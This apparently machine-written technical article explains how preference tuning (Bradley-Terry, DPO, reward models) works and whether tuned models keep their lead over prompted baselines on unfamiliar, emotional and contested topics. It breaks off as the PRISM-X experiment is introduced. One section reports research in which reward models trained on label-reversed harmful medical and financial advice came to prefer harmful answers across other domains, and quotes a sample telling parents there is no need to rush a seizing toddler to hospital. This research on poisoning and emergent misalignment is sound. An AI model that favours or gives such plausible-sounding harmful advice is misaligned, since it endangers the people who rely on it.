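# How well preference-tuned language models keep their advantage over prompted models on unfamiliar, emotional and contested topics

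## What is compared, and what makes a prompt unfamiliar

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Most of the assistants people use today have also gone through preference tuning, a further kind of training in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare responses and pick the better one. A cheaper alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put instructions, examples or facts about the user into its prompt. A model that developers steer only in this way is a prompted baseline. People usually favour the tuned model in side-by-side tests, but it is harder to say how far this preference extends to subjects on which developers did not collect judgements, including some that are painful or politically divisive. The answer depends on which model the tuned one is compared with, how one counts the result, and which body of data a prompt must differ from to count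 as new.

### How preference tuning works

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. That text comes from people with all levels of skill and all sorts of purposes, so a model that imitates it faithfully will also repeat their mistakes. If half the population holds a misconception, the model will repeat it about half the time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows what the model imitates by training it on high-quality example responses.

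Preference tuning usually comes third. In the standard procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Judging two answers is often easier than writing an expert one, so developers can gather a lot of these pairs. To learn from them they need a rule that connects "this answer won" to a number, and the popular choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

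$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first. The reward $r$ is a hidden score for an answer to that prompt. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt would not change the predicted choices. Rewards can therefore rank answers to the same prompt but can't show whether the model handles one prompt better than another.

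In the older method, developers first train a reward model, which scores any response, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model they started with, partly because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the ideal model under that penalised objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward, the awkward term cancels. What remains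 is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as it can:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$D$ is the set of judged pairs, $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the set. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the fixed reference model. $g(y)$ is the gap between the two on a logarithmic scale, positive for an answer that training has made more likely and negative for one it has made less likely. The positive number $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled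 the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser, the expression inside $\sigma$ is about 0.14, the implied chance of the right verdict is 53%, and the loss for the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the largest effect on its weights.

The average runs only over the prompts in $D$, so the formula doesn't directly constrain the tuned model's behavior on other prompts. That behavior is a by-product of weights that all prompts share, and it may be good or bad.

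### Better than what?

Researchers compare tuned models with at least four kinds of baseline. The first is a pretrained model with a prompt. The second is an SFT model, used to measure what training on preference comparisons adds to imitation. The third is a generic model, meaning an off-the-shelf assistant that its developer has already tuned. The fourth is a generic model with details about the user in its prompt, such as age and employment or a summary of past conversations.

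Papers do not always mean the same thing by "Base". *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses it for models straight from pretraining, such as Llama-3.1-8B. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a blinded experiment in which 530 people returned to judge models tuned on preferences collected two years earlier, "Base" is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already preference-tuned. A tuned model's advantage over a pretrained model reflects the combined effect of all the later training. Its advantage over an Instruct model should be smaller, because it reflects only the effect of adding more judgements to a finished assistant.

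So an advantage has meaning only relative to a stated baseline. In PRISM-X, the same model with pooled tuning (on all users' judgements together, without distinguishing between users) won an estimated 58% of pairings against the generic model and 64% against the generic model with user details in its prompt. The second opponent was weaker, and a better prompt might have made it stronger.

### Win rates, odds and worths

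Those percentages are win rates, meaning the share of comparisons that a model wins. In a two-way comparison, 50% is a tie. When people pick a favourite out of four, chance alone would give each model 25%, so 30% can be a good result. Some researchers compare two models directly, while others compare each model with the same reference, such as a human-written text, and then look at the difference between their win rates.

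Statisticians often prefer odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A win rate of 58% gives odds of 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. In a regression on people's choices, it measures how strongly they favour a model over the baseline, and 1 means no advantage. Odds ratios tend to sound larger than the win rates behind them. For example, an odds ratio of 1.6 between two models corresponds to a win rate of about 62%.

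If people rank several models, the Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to the whole list. Every model $j$ has a positive worth $\lambda_j$, and its chance of coming first is its share of the total:

$$P(j \text{ first}) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Once the first-place model is removed, the same rule applies to second place among the rest, and so on down the ranking. In PRISM-X, the generic model had a worth of 0.22 and the model with pooled tuning had a worth of 0.30. The tuned model's chance of ranking above the generic one is therefore 0.30/(0.30 + 0.22), the 58% given earlier.

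The measured advantage depends on how participants' rankings are summarised. Kirk and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.60 for pooled tuning over the generic model when they counted only each participant's first choice, and 1.30 when they used the complete rankings, from largely the same trials. Both methods are legitimate. The first measures how often participants rank a model first, and the second measures how well it does across the whole ranking. If one study reports 1.6 and another reports 1.3, the choice of method may explain the whole difference.

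### Unfamiliar to which data?

A prompt is out-of-distribution if a particular training set contains no prompts of its kind. The claim must name the training set, because a current model has learned from several. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on how language systems handle new material. They treat where the mismatch occurs, such as between pretraining and test data or between fine-tuning and test data, as a basic property of any such experiment. They also distinguish changes in the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, from changes in the right output for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$. For preference data, the input is a prompt with its candidate answers, and the output is the verdict on those answers.

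A new topic changes the inputs and may also change the verdicts. Hupkes and colleagues give an example from product reviews, where "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara.

A prompt on a familiar topic can still be unfamiliar in its task or format. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, the format, the scoring rule and the judge can shift for language models, as well as the prompts. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which describes the dataset behind PRISM-X, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries converse with 21 models and rate the answers. They instructed the models to keep each answer to about 50 words, so a long essay would be new in form even on a subject that PRISM covers well.

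Different raters can prefer opposite responses to the same prompts. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, an analysis of seven preference datasets, found that users of the forum site Reddit favour jokes and informality, whereas the raters behind PRISM and another dataset, HH-RLHF, mark them down. Learning one group's taste thoroughly would make a model do worse with the other group, and more data from the first group would not help.

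Prompts can also become unfamiliar over time. Words change meaning, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a term of abuse becoming slang for something good. New events also come up in conversation. PRISM dates from the end of 2023 and the PRISM-X conversations from September 2025, when some participants wanted to talk about that month's assassination of Charlie Kirk. Kirk and colleagues class controversial conversation as familiar because PRISM had plenty of it, but no judgement from 2023 could have dealt with that event. The label "familiar" therefore fits the instruction participants received better than it fits some of the prompts they typed.

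Pretraining may have included thousands of pages about grief, so a prompt about grief can be new to the preference data but familiar to the model. Text that is truly new to a model is hard to find. To get such text, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written stories with practically no spelling mistakes, and then added typos. Nobody can do the equivalent with a commercial model, whose training text is often secret. Hupkes and colleagues have a category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume their test data is new. With a generic model, the developer's own tuning after pretraining is another unknown. Emotional wellbeing, the only domain that PRISM-X treats as unfamiliar, was not a domain in PRISM, but Meta's tuning data may have included a lot of it.

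The question still matters. A tuned model and the baseline it was built from share the same pretraining, so its breadth helps both and gives neither an advantage. The tuned model also learned from the preference pairs which answers people like, and this narrower learning may or may not carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Broad pretraining also has limits, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* warns of abrupt failures when the language changes or the jargon becomes very specialised.

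### Sensitive topics and unfamiliar ones

A difficult subject can still be well represented in a model's training data, as PRISM shows. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial in the person's own community or country. Four of the six were thus designed to lean towards disagreement. Abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and gender identity each formed a distinct cluster of prompts, and 158 people opened a conversation about abortion. A model tuned on PRISM is therefore probably less familiar with requests to debug a program, which are routine in many other datasets, than with prompts about abortion.

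Even emotional topics were present to some extent. The instruction for the values conversations mentioned family and relationships, and managing relationships became one of the clusters. The instruction for PRISM-X's emotional domain is therefore new, but the subject matter is only partly new.

The distinction affects whether more data would help. If a tuned model's lead shrinks on abortion because it had too few examples, the developer can collect more. But if the cause is disagreement, with half of people wanting the model to take a side and half wanting it to stay neutral, Bradley-Terry has to give the two answers the same reward, however many judgements are collected. PRISM offers some evidence of such splits. In one group of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed when the question was held fixed.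 In the American sample, the best of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of being a person's top choice among the four on offer.

There is also good evidence that models' rankings depend on what people talk about. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations and lower in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. These results don't explain why, because developers had trained the models on other data of their own choosing, and controversial topics may have been new to some models but not others.

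A test that cleanly separated the effects of unfamiliarity and sensitivity would need both neutral and sensitive subjects, with familiar and unfamiliar examples of each. PRISM-X has three of these four combinations but no subject that is both unfamiliar and neutral. If the tuned model had done poorly on emotional wellbeing, it would have been unclear whether the cause was the subject's novelty or its emotional content.

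### Two measures of robustness

Let $S_m(f)$ be the score of model $m$ on familiar prompts and $S_m(u)$ its score on unfamiliar ones. The generalisation gap is the loss in moving from one to the other:

$$G_m = S_m(f) - S_m(u)$$

It concerns one model by itself. The ranking advantage needs two, a tuned model $t$ and a baseline $b$. On prompts of kind $d$ it is $A(d) = S_t(d) - S_b(d)$, and the change in advantage is

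$$C = A(u) - A(f) = G_b - G_t$$

A tuned model can do much worse on new prompts and keep its whole lead over the prompted baseline, if the baseline does worse by the same amount.

Karouzos and colleagues report figures that come close to this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. A model judge (a language model that picks the better response in place of a person) compared each summary with a human-written one. The scores are the percentage of comparisons that the model's summary won.

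| Model | Reddit posts (familiar) | News articles (unfamiliar) | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| Pretrained | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |

The DPO model lost almost 32 points on news, and the pretrained model, which had no Reddit training to overfit to, lost 29. News was harder for all three models. The DPO model's lead over the pretrained model therefore fell only slightly, from 44.9 points to 42.1. Its lead over the SFT model fell more, from 30.3 to 22.0, so how robust the DPO model appears depends on the baseline.

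Whether an advantage held can also depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds, and neither scale is the correct one. In odds, the advantage over the pretrained model fell from about 10.9 to 7.3, and the advantage over the SFT model fell from 6.0 to 2.5. Percentage points understate differences near 100%, where there is little room left to improve, and odds magnify them.

Experiments in which people choose directly between models usually work in odds, and estimate the change inside a regression. With $U$ equal to 1 for an unfamiliar prompt and 0 otherwise, the model is

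$$\log \text{odds}(t \text{ over } b) = \alpha + \gamma U$$

The advantage on familiar prompts is the odds ratio $e^{\alpha}$. The interaction between model and domain is $\gamma$, and on unfamiliar prompts the odds ratio is multiplied by $e^{\gamma}$. This factor is 1 if the advantage is unchanged and 0.5 if the odds ratio has halved. For the DPO and SFT models above, it would be about 0.41.

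## What theory and reward-model tests predict

In the mathematical ideal of preference tuning, a tuned model's lead over its reference model on unfamiliar prompts should depend mostly on how well the learned rewards fit those prompts. Researchers can check this fit without recruiting people to hold conversations. They give a reward model two answers, one already known to be better, and see whether the better answer gets the higher score.

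### The ideal tuned model

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, write the penalised objective for a single prompt $x$ in the standard form, which with the penalty's weight called $\beta$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

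The first term is the average reward of the answers that the tuned model $\pi$ writes. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge.

The best $\pi$ is the rescaled reference model from which DPO starts. To see why, write that model as

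$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward turns the whole objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

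The tuned model has no influence on the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For any two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model is equally likely to write either, people prefer the first, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the learned reward of the preferred answer is higher by 1, the tuned model is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to write that answer as the other, which gives it a probability of 0.88. On a less familiar subject, the learned difference might be only 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.60. If the learned reward ranks the answers in the wrong order and the difference is −0.2, the probability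 is 0.40. Since the reference model writes the preferred answer half the time, the tuned model's advantage is 38 percentage points if the difference stays at 1, 10 if it falls to 0.2, and −10 if it is −0.2.

A lighter penalty increases both the gain from accurate rewards and the harm from wrong ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same incorrect reward difference of −0.2 gives the better answer a probability of only 0.12.

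The result also depends on how often the reference model already writes the better answer. If it does so only one time in ten, a learned difference of 1 (with $\beta$ back at 0.5) raises that to 45%, so the worse answer is still more likely. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, warns that when the subject changes, the penalty can keep the tuned model from adapting because it ties the model to a reference fitted to the training subjects.

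### Why style may travel further than judgement

The formula treats every prompt separately, as if the model could change its answers about cooking without changing its answers about grief. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one subject also affects its answers on others, and some of these effects are more useful than others.

If people tend to pick the clearer and more complete answer, that preference appears in nearly every training batch, whatever the topic, while preferences about whether to take a side on abortion appear only in the pairs about abortion. Suppose that on familiar prompts style contributes 0.6 to the better answer's reward lead and topic-specific judgement contributes 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the total of 1 gives the 88% from before. On a new topic where style still contributes 0.6 but judgement contributes nothing, the probability falls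 to 77%. If a judgement carried over from another topic is wrong for the new one and contributes −0.8, the lead is −0.2 and the model does worse than its reference, even though its style still helps.

Li and colleagues explain more exactly what a model can carry over from training to prompts it hasn't seen. They assume a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle$, where $\phi$ lists features of the prompt and answer, and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. If the features are clarity and neutrality, and all the answers to the training prompts are equally neutral, the weight on neutrality can't be learned from training. A political prompt may then be the first case in which that weight decides which answer gets the higher reward.

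Their key assumption, feature coverage, rules this out in the long run:

$$\phi(x,y) = V_S\, b(x,y) + e(x,y), \qquad \|e(x,y)\| \le \epsilon_n, \quad \epsilon_n = O(1/n)$$

The matrix $V_S$ contains the directions in which the features of the model's answers vary across the $n$ training prompts. The part $V_S\, b$ is a combination of those directions, and $e$ is the remainder, which the training prompts don't cover. Li and colleagues assume that even the largest remainder shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. They then prove that, with high probability, the tuned model's average score on the penalised objective is below the best achievable by at most order $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts would therefore roughly halve the bound. Adding more features doesn't change this rate.

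The theorem gives a real reason to expect some generalisation, but a weaker one for new subjects. It averages over the same population of prompts that supplied the training sample, so its guarantee covers new prompts of a familiar kind, but not a move from trivia to bereavement. Li and colleagues also assume that the true rewards on the training prompts are available, but developers have to estimate them from people's choices. Their simulations confirm the rate in small problems with 24 and 32 dimensions and involve no language model. For the stochastic method closest to ordinary training, they match the rate by running $n^4$ steps, which is a trillion for a thousand prompts. The useful part is the coverage condition, which suggests that the advantage should survive on a new topic when the good and bad answers differ in ways that answers in the training data also differed.

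### Near-unanimous verdicts

Learned preferences can be fragile even when the training data covers the right features. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, looked at what the Bradley-Terry model implies about comparisons that nobody made. If people have compared answer A with C, and C with B, the model also gives a prediction for A against B, because the odds multiply:

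$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1 - p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}}{1 - p_{AC}} \times \frac{p_{CB}}{1 - p_{CB}}$$

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, A beats C in 99% of the data and C beats B in 2%. One training run learns 99.99% for the first comparison and another learns 98.01%, both within one percentage point of the data. The two models look practically identical on that comparison, but the odds of A beating C are 9,999 to 1 in the first and about 49 to 1 in the second. Multiplying those odds by C's odds of about 1 to 49 against B gives the odds for the unseen comparison, A against B. A wins 99.5% of the time in the first model and 50% in the second. (The paper prints 96% for the first, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Near these values, a one-point change in one known probability moves the unseen one by more than 20 points. Where people split evenly on both known comparisons, the same change moves it by about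 one point. This particular instability therefore comes from near-unanimous preferences, not sharply divided opinion.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested this on a language model. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds, fixing one comparison at 99% and varying a second from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. They then asked each trained model 200 times about the third pair, which never appeared in the data, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The learned preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some swings occurred outside the region where the theory predicts them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation.

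A developer can soften the strongest preferences, which represents them less faithfully, or collect rankings of three or more answers, which the analysis shows are more stable but which are more expensive to collect. Softening would make little sense for pairs in which everyone agrees that one answer is dangerous. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest accepting the fragility when a model is meant only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and softening when it has to serve broad domains.

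### How much accuracy reward models lose

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers separately. They took a small reward model trained partly on English summaries and translated the texts (the prompts), the summaries (the answers) or both into French, Spanish and German. They then measured the model's accuracy (the share of pairs it ordered correctly) and its calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy).

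| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Foreign prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by two points, and foreign answers lowered it by nearly seven. LeVine and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than they had expected. The reward model must have scored the summaries largely on their own qualities and much less on how they related to the source text. That is a weakness in the reward model, but it fits the idea that general habits of style carry over.

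When the answers were slightly garbled, the model's accuracy dropped faster than its confidence, so it was often confident and wrong. When they were badly garbled, its confidence collapsed too, and the calibration error became very small. The risk is therefore greatest for answers close to the training data, which look normal enough to get confident scores. LeVine and colleagues say that scrambled words don't represent any real-world shift, and translation changes the language more than the subject, so the figures are better evidence of the pattern than of the size of the loss on emotional or political prompts.

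DPO's loss implies a reward equal to $\beta$ times the log-probability gap $g(y)$. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with explicit reward models trained on the same pairs. They used three language models of two to seven billion parameters, trained each on one of three preference datasets, and tested it on that dataset and five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data, so the two were nearly even, but in over 90% of those on unfamiliar data. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The explicit model was also more accurate when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they changed only the source of the answers.

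A later benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), supports this finding. It tested 24 reward models, including two from the open Tulu 3 project that share the same Llama backbone. The model with an explicit reward head ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model. So a DPO model can learn the training judgements as well as a model with an explicit reward head and still apply them less accurately to new material.

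RMGAP tests whether reward models can pick the answer whose style suits the prompt. Zhou and Li took 1,097 tasks, had language models write four answers to each in different styles, and wrote a prompt for each answer that made it the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best reward model ordered 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right answer out of four 49% of the time, against 25% for chance. A reward model can therefore have a strong general preference in style and still be bad at picking the style a particular user asked for. The general preference is the part that carries over to new topics, and it will help only where people there share it.

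A model's lead can also shrink or disappear when the dataset changes but the broad goal stays the same. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on the verdicts of a smaller one and measured how far the large model's accuracy exceeded the small one's. With Qwen models trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the lead was 1.48 points on that data and 0.52 on a different harmlessness dataset. With another training method, the large model did slightly worse than the small one on new data. These differences are small, and the datasets vary in prompts, writing style and annotators all at once. Le and colleagues suspect that the large model drifts towards features specific to its training dataset.

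### Values against style

The most direct test of reward models on moral and political subjects uses prompts from PRISM. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) matched 24 prompts to statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote answers leaning towards opposite sides of the statement, and Ghate and colleagues had every answer rewritten in 16 styles that varied in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They combined the answers with 288 invented users, whose values came from real survey respondents, to get 165,888 comparisons. Four general language models acting as judges and two trained reward models then had to choose the answer that a given user would prefer.

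The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when the prompt contained the user's full profile, with about 200 statements on values and four on style. With only the relevant facts, they exceeded 99%. That figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 could find the right answer from those facts. Still, the comparison shows that the difficulty is picking out what is relevant in a long description of a person. Personalising a model by pasting in a user's biography will run into the same problem.

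In the most telling comparisons, models chose between an answer that matched the user's values but not their preferred style and one that matched the style but not the values. Without instructions about which to prioritize, the models chose the answer with the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points and by 47 for one of the trained reward models. The imbalance remained when Ghate and colleagues used equal numbers of statements about values and style, so the length of the values section doesn't explain it.

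When they had no information about the user, the models tended to choose secular answers and, with some exceptions, long and formal ones. A developer who used such a model as the source of rewards would pass these preferences on to the tuned model, including on religious and moral questions that the developer never considered. The effect on the tuned model's ranking depends on who ranks it. Devout users who like long answers, for example, would think the style had improved but the substance had become worse.

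The answers in EVALUESTEER are synthetic, and real people's values and tastes are less consistent than those of its invented users. The benchmark also tests off-the-shelf models and doesn't compare familiar with unfamiliar prompts. It is evidence that reward models respond more to style than to values, so an advantage based on style would be more likely to persist when the topic changes.

### When a bad preference spreads

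Judgements about substance can also transfer to new topics, sometimes alarmingly well. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, took two strong open reward models and trained each further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the labels reversed so that the harmful answer counted as the better one. The harmful answers were plausible. In one, the parents of a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure are told that there is usually no need to rush to hospital. Puri and Prakash then tested the models on advice in eight domains, using pairs written by a different language model so that quirks of style in the training pairs could not explain the result. As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled better.

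The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Test pairs | Before training | Politeness control | Harmful medical pairs | Harmful financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0 | 22.2 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Financial | 0 | 3.0 | 83.0 | 100 |
| Legal | 0 | 13.0 | 97.0 | 100 |
| Relationships | 0 | 2.0 | 55.0 | 90.0 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 36.9 |

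Averaged over the seven domains absent from each model's training, the medically trained model ranked the harmful answer higher in 86.0% of pairs and the financially trained one in 97.3%. This is emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training leads to broad bad behaviour. Researchers had previously studied it in language models. The medical pairs met the coverage condition for soundness because their answers differed in it, so training could set the weight on soundness, but it gave that weight the wrong sign for every subject at once.

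The effect weakened as questions became less like the training data. Medical training affected relationship advice least, and the reversed preference usually didn't appear on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The models therefore seem to have learned something closer to a preference for bad advice that sounds reasonable than a general preference for harm.

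RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models, would have given little sign of the reversal. The reversed models lost only about 5 points overall, and 7 to 11 points on safety questions. They still scored higher overall than the study's other reward model did before anyone tampered with it.

The underlying language models' preferences were harder to reverse. After DPO on the same pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct assigned the harmful answer the higher probability in 67 to 71% of test pairs, up from 25%, and Qwen3-8B did so in about 30%, up from 22.5%. None of the DPO models' 800 answers to open-ended questions was misaligned. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model against a reversed reward model, so nobody yet knows how much of the reversal would appear in its answers. Almost all their results come from single training runs, on two reward models from the same laboratory.

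The politeness control left most verdicts intact, but the average gap between the rewards for the sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 points to 3. The angle between the model's internal representations of the two answers also shrank, from about 30 degrees to 4. Harmless training on a narrow topic had reduced the reward differences on every subject tested. By the formula for the optimum, smaller differences mean a smaller advantage. A developer could offset a uniform reduction by lowering $\beta$, but a smaller error in the rewards would then be enough to reverse a verdict.

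### Training for the worst case

One proposed remedy is to train for a mixture of prompts less favourable than the one in the dataset. In distributionally robust training, the model minimises its loss on the worst distribution $D$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training data $D_{\text{src}}$:

$$\min_r \; \max_{D:\, d(D,\, D_{\text{src}}) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

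*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies this through a small change to ordinary training. For each batch of pairs, the algorithm finds the weights that make the total loss as large as possible while staying within $\rho$ of equal weights. It then updates the model using those weights, so the pairs the model currently gets wrong count for more.

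In tests of a reward model built on Gemma-2B, the average score on the original RewardBench rose only slightly at $\rho = 0.2$, from 72.3 to 72.9, which is close to the run-to-run variation. The reasoning score rose from 66.8 to 71.4, but the score on difficult chat prompts fell from 45.0 to 42.5. The average dropped to 61.0 at $\rho = 0.4$ and to 46.4 at $\rho = 1$.

A robust version of DPO did better, raising the score on the unfamiliar MT-Bench data from 61.1 to 64.4 at $\rho = 0.4$ and the score on familiar data from 60.9 to 62.2. On a second unfamiliar dataset, the best setting was 0.8 and the gain was only 1.4 points. A developer facing an unknown subject would have to choose $\rho$ without knowing which setting works there. If a dataset has only a few pairs about bereavement, reweighting can increase their influence on the model, but it can't add such pairs to a dataset that has none.

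Other remedies work on the model's internal features or on its reference. Le and colleagues penalize the reward model when its internal representation of an answer moves away from the one it had before training. With training on the UltraFeedback dataset, the penalty raised the large model's lead over its small teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But even with the penalty, a Qwen model trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset stayed 2.6 points below its teacher on the same helpfulness data. Jia trains a reward model across several subjects so that it can guide tuning on the next one, and also fits the reference to the new subject. The method beat strong baselines on 22 held-out sets of text, but it needs example answers from the new subject, which are unavailable for a topic that nobody anticipated.

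### From a reward model's accuracy to people's rankings

A reward model's accuracy on emotional or political prompts only loosely predicts how people would rank the model tuned with it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained language models against reward models of varying accuracy in a synthetic setting, where they could check the results. Accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with the final model's performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different language models. In the experiments of *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), which scored answers for relevance, factuality and completeness, the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several such findings as evidence that accuracy alone is not enough.

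This is partly because accuracy measures only which answer has the higher reward, while at the optimum the tuned model's behaviour also depends on how much higher that reward is. Learned reward differences of 1 and 0.2 both count as correct, but in the two-answer example the first gave the better answer a probability of 0.88 and the second gave it 0.60.

Accuracy tests also use existing answers, whereas during reinforcement learning the language model writes new ones and moves towards whatever scores well, including answers with a flaw that the reward model overlooks. Such answers may be common in the tuned model's output even if they are rare in the test set. This problem is called overoptimisation, and Wen and colleagues find that accuracy does not always predict how much of it will occur.

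Still, a reward that is more accurate on unfamiliar data can produce a better model. Lin and colleagues tuned the same small model separately with an explicit reward, which had been the more accurate on such data, and with DPO's implicit reward. The prompts and the model's answers changed during tuning. The model initially won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4. After two rounds, it won 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. However, a language model judged the comparisons, and they tested instruction following, where people's tastes differ less than they do on abortion or grief.

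Reward-model accuracy also doesn't measure how well the baseline performs. Tuning with an accurate reward model may improve little on a generic model that already responds well to distress, while a mediocre reward model may be enough to beat a baseline that responds poorly.

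## A blinded experiment with returning users: PRISM-X

When people talk to finished models and choose between them, their choices already reflect the quality of the baseline. PRISM-X, published in May 2026, ran this kind of test with people whose judgements had supplied the tuning data. These participants compared tuned and prompted models in three kinds of conversation that appeared in the data and one that did not.

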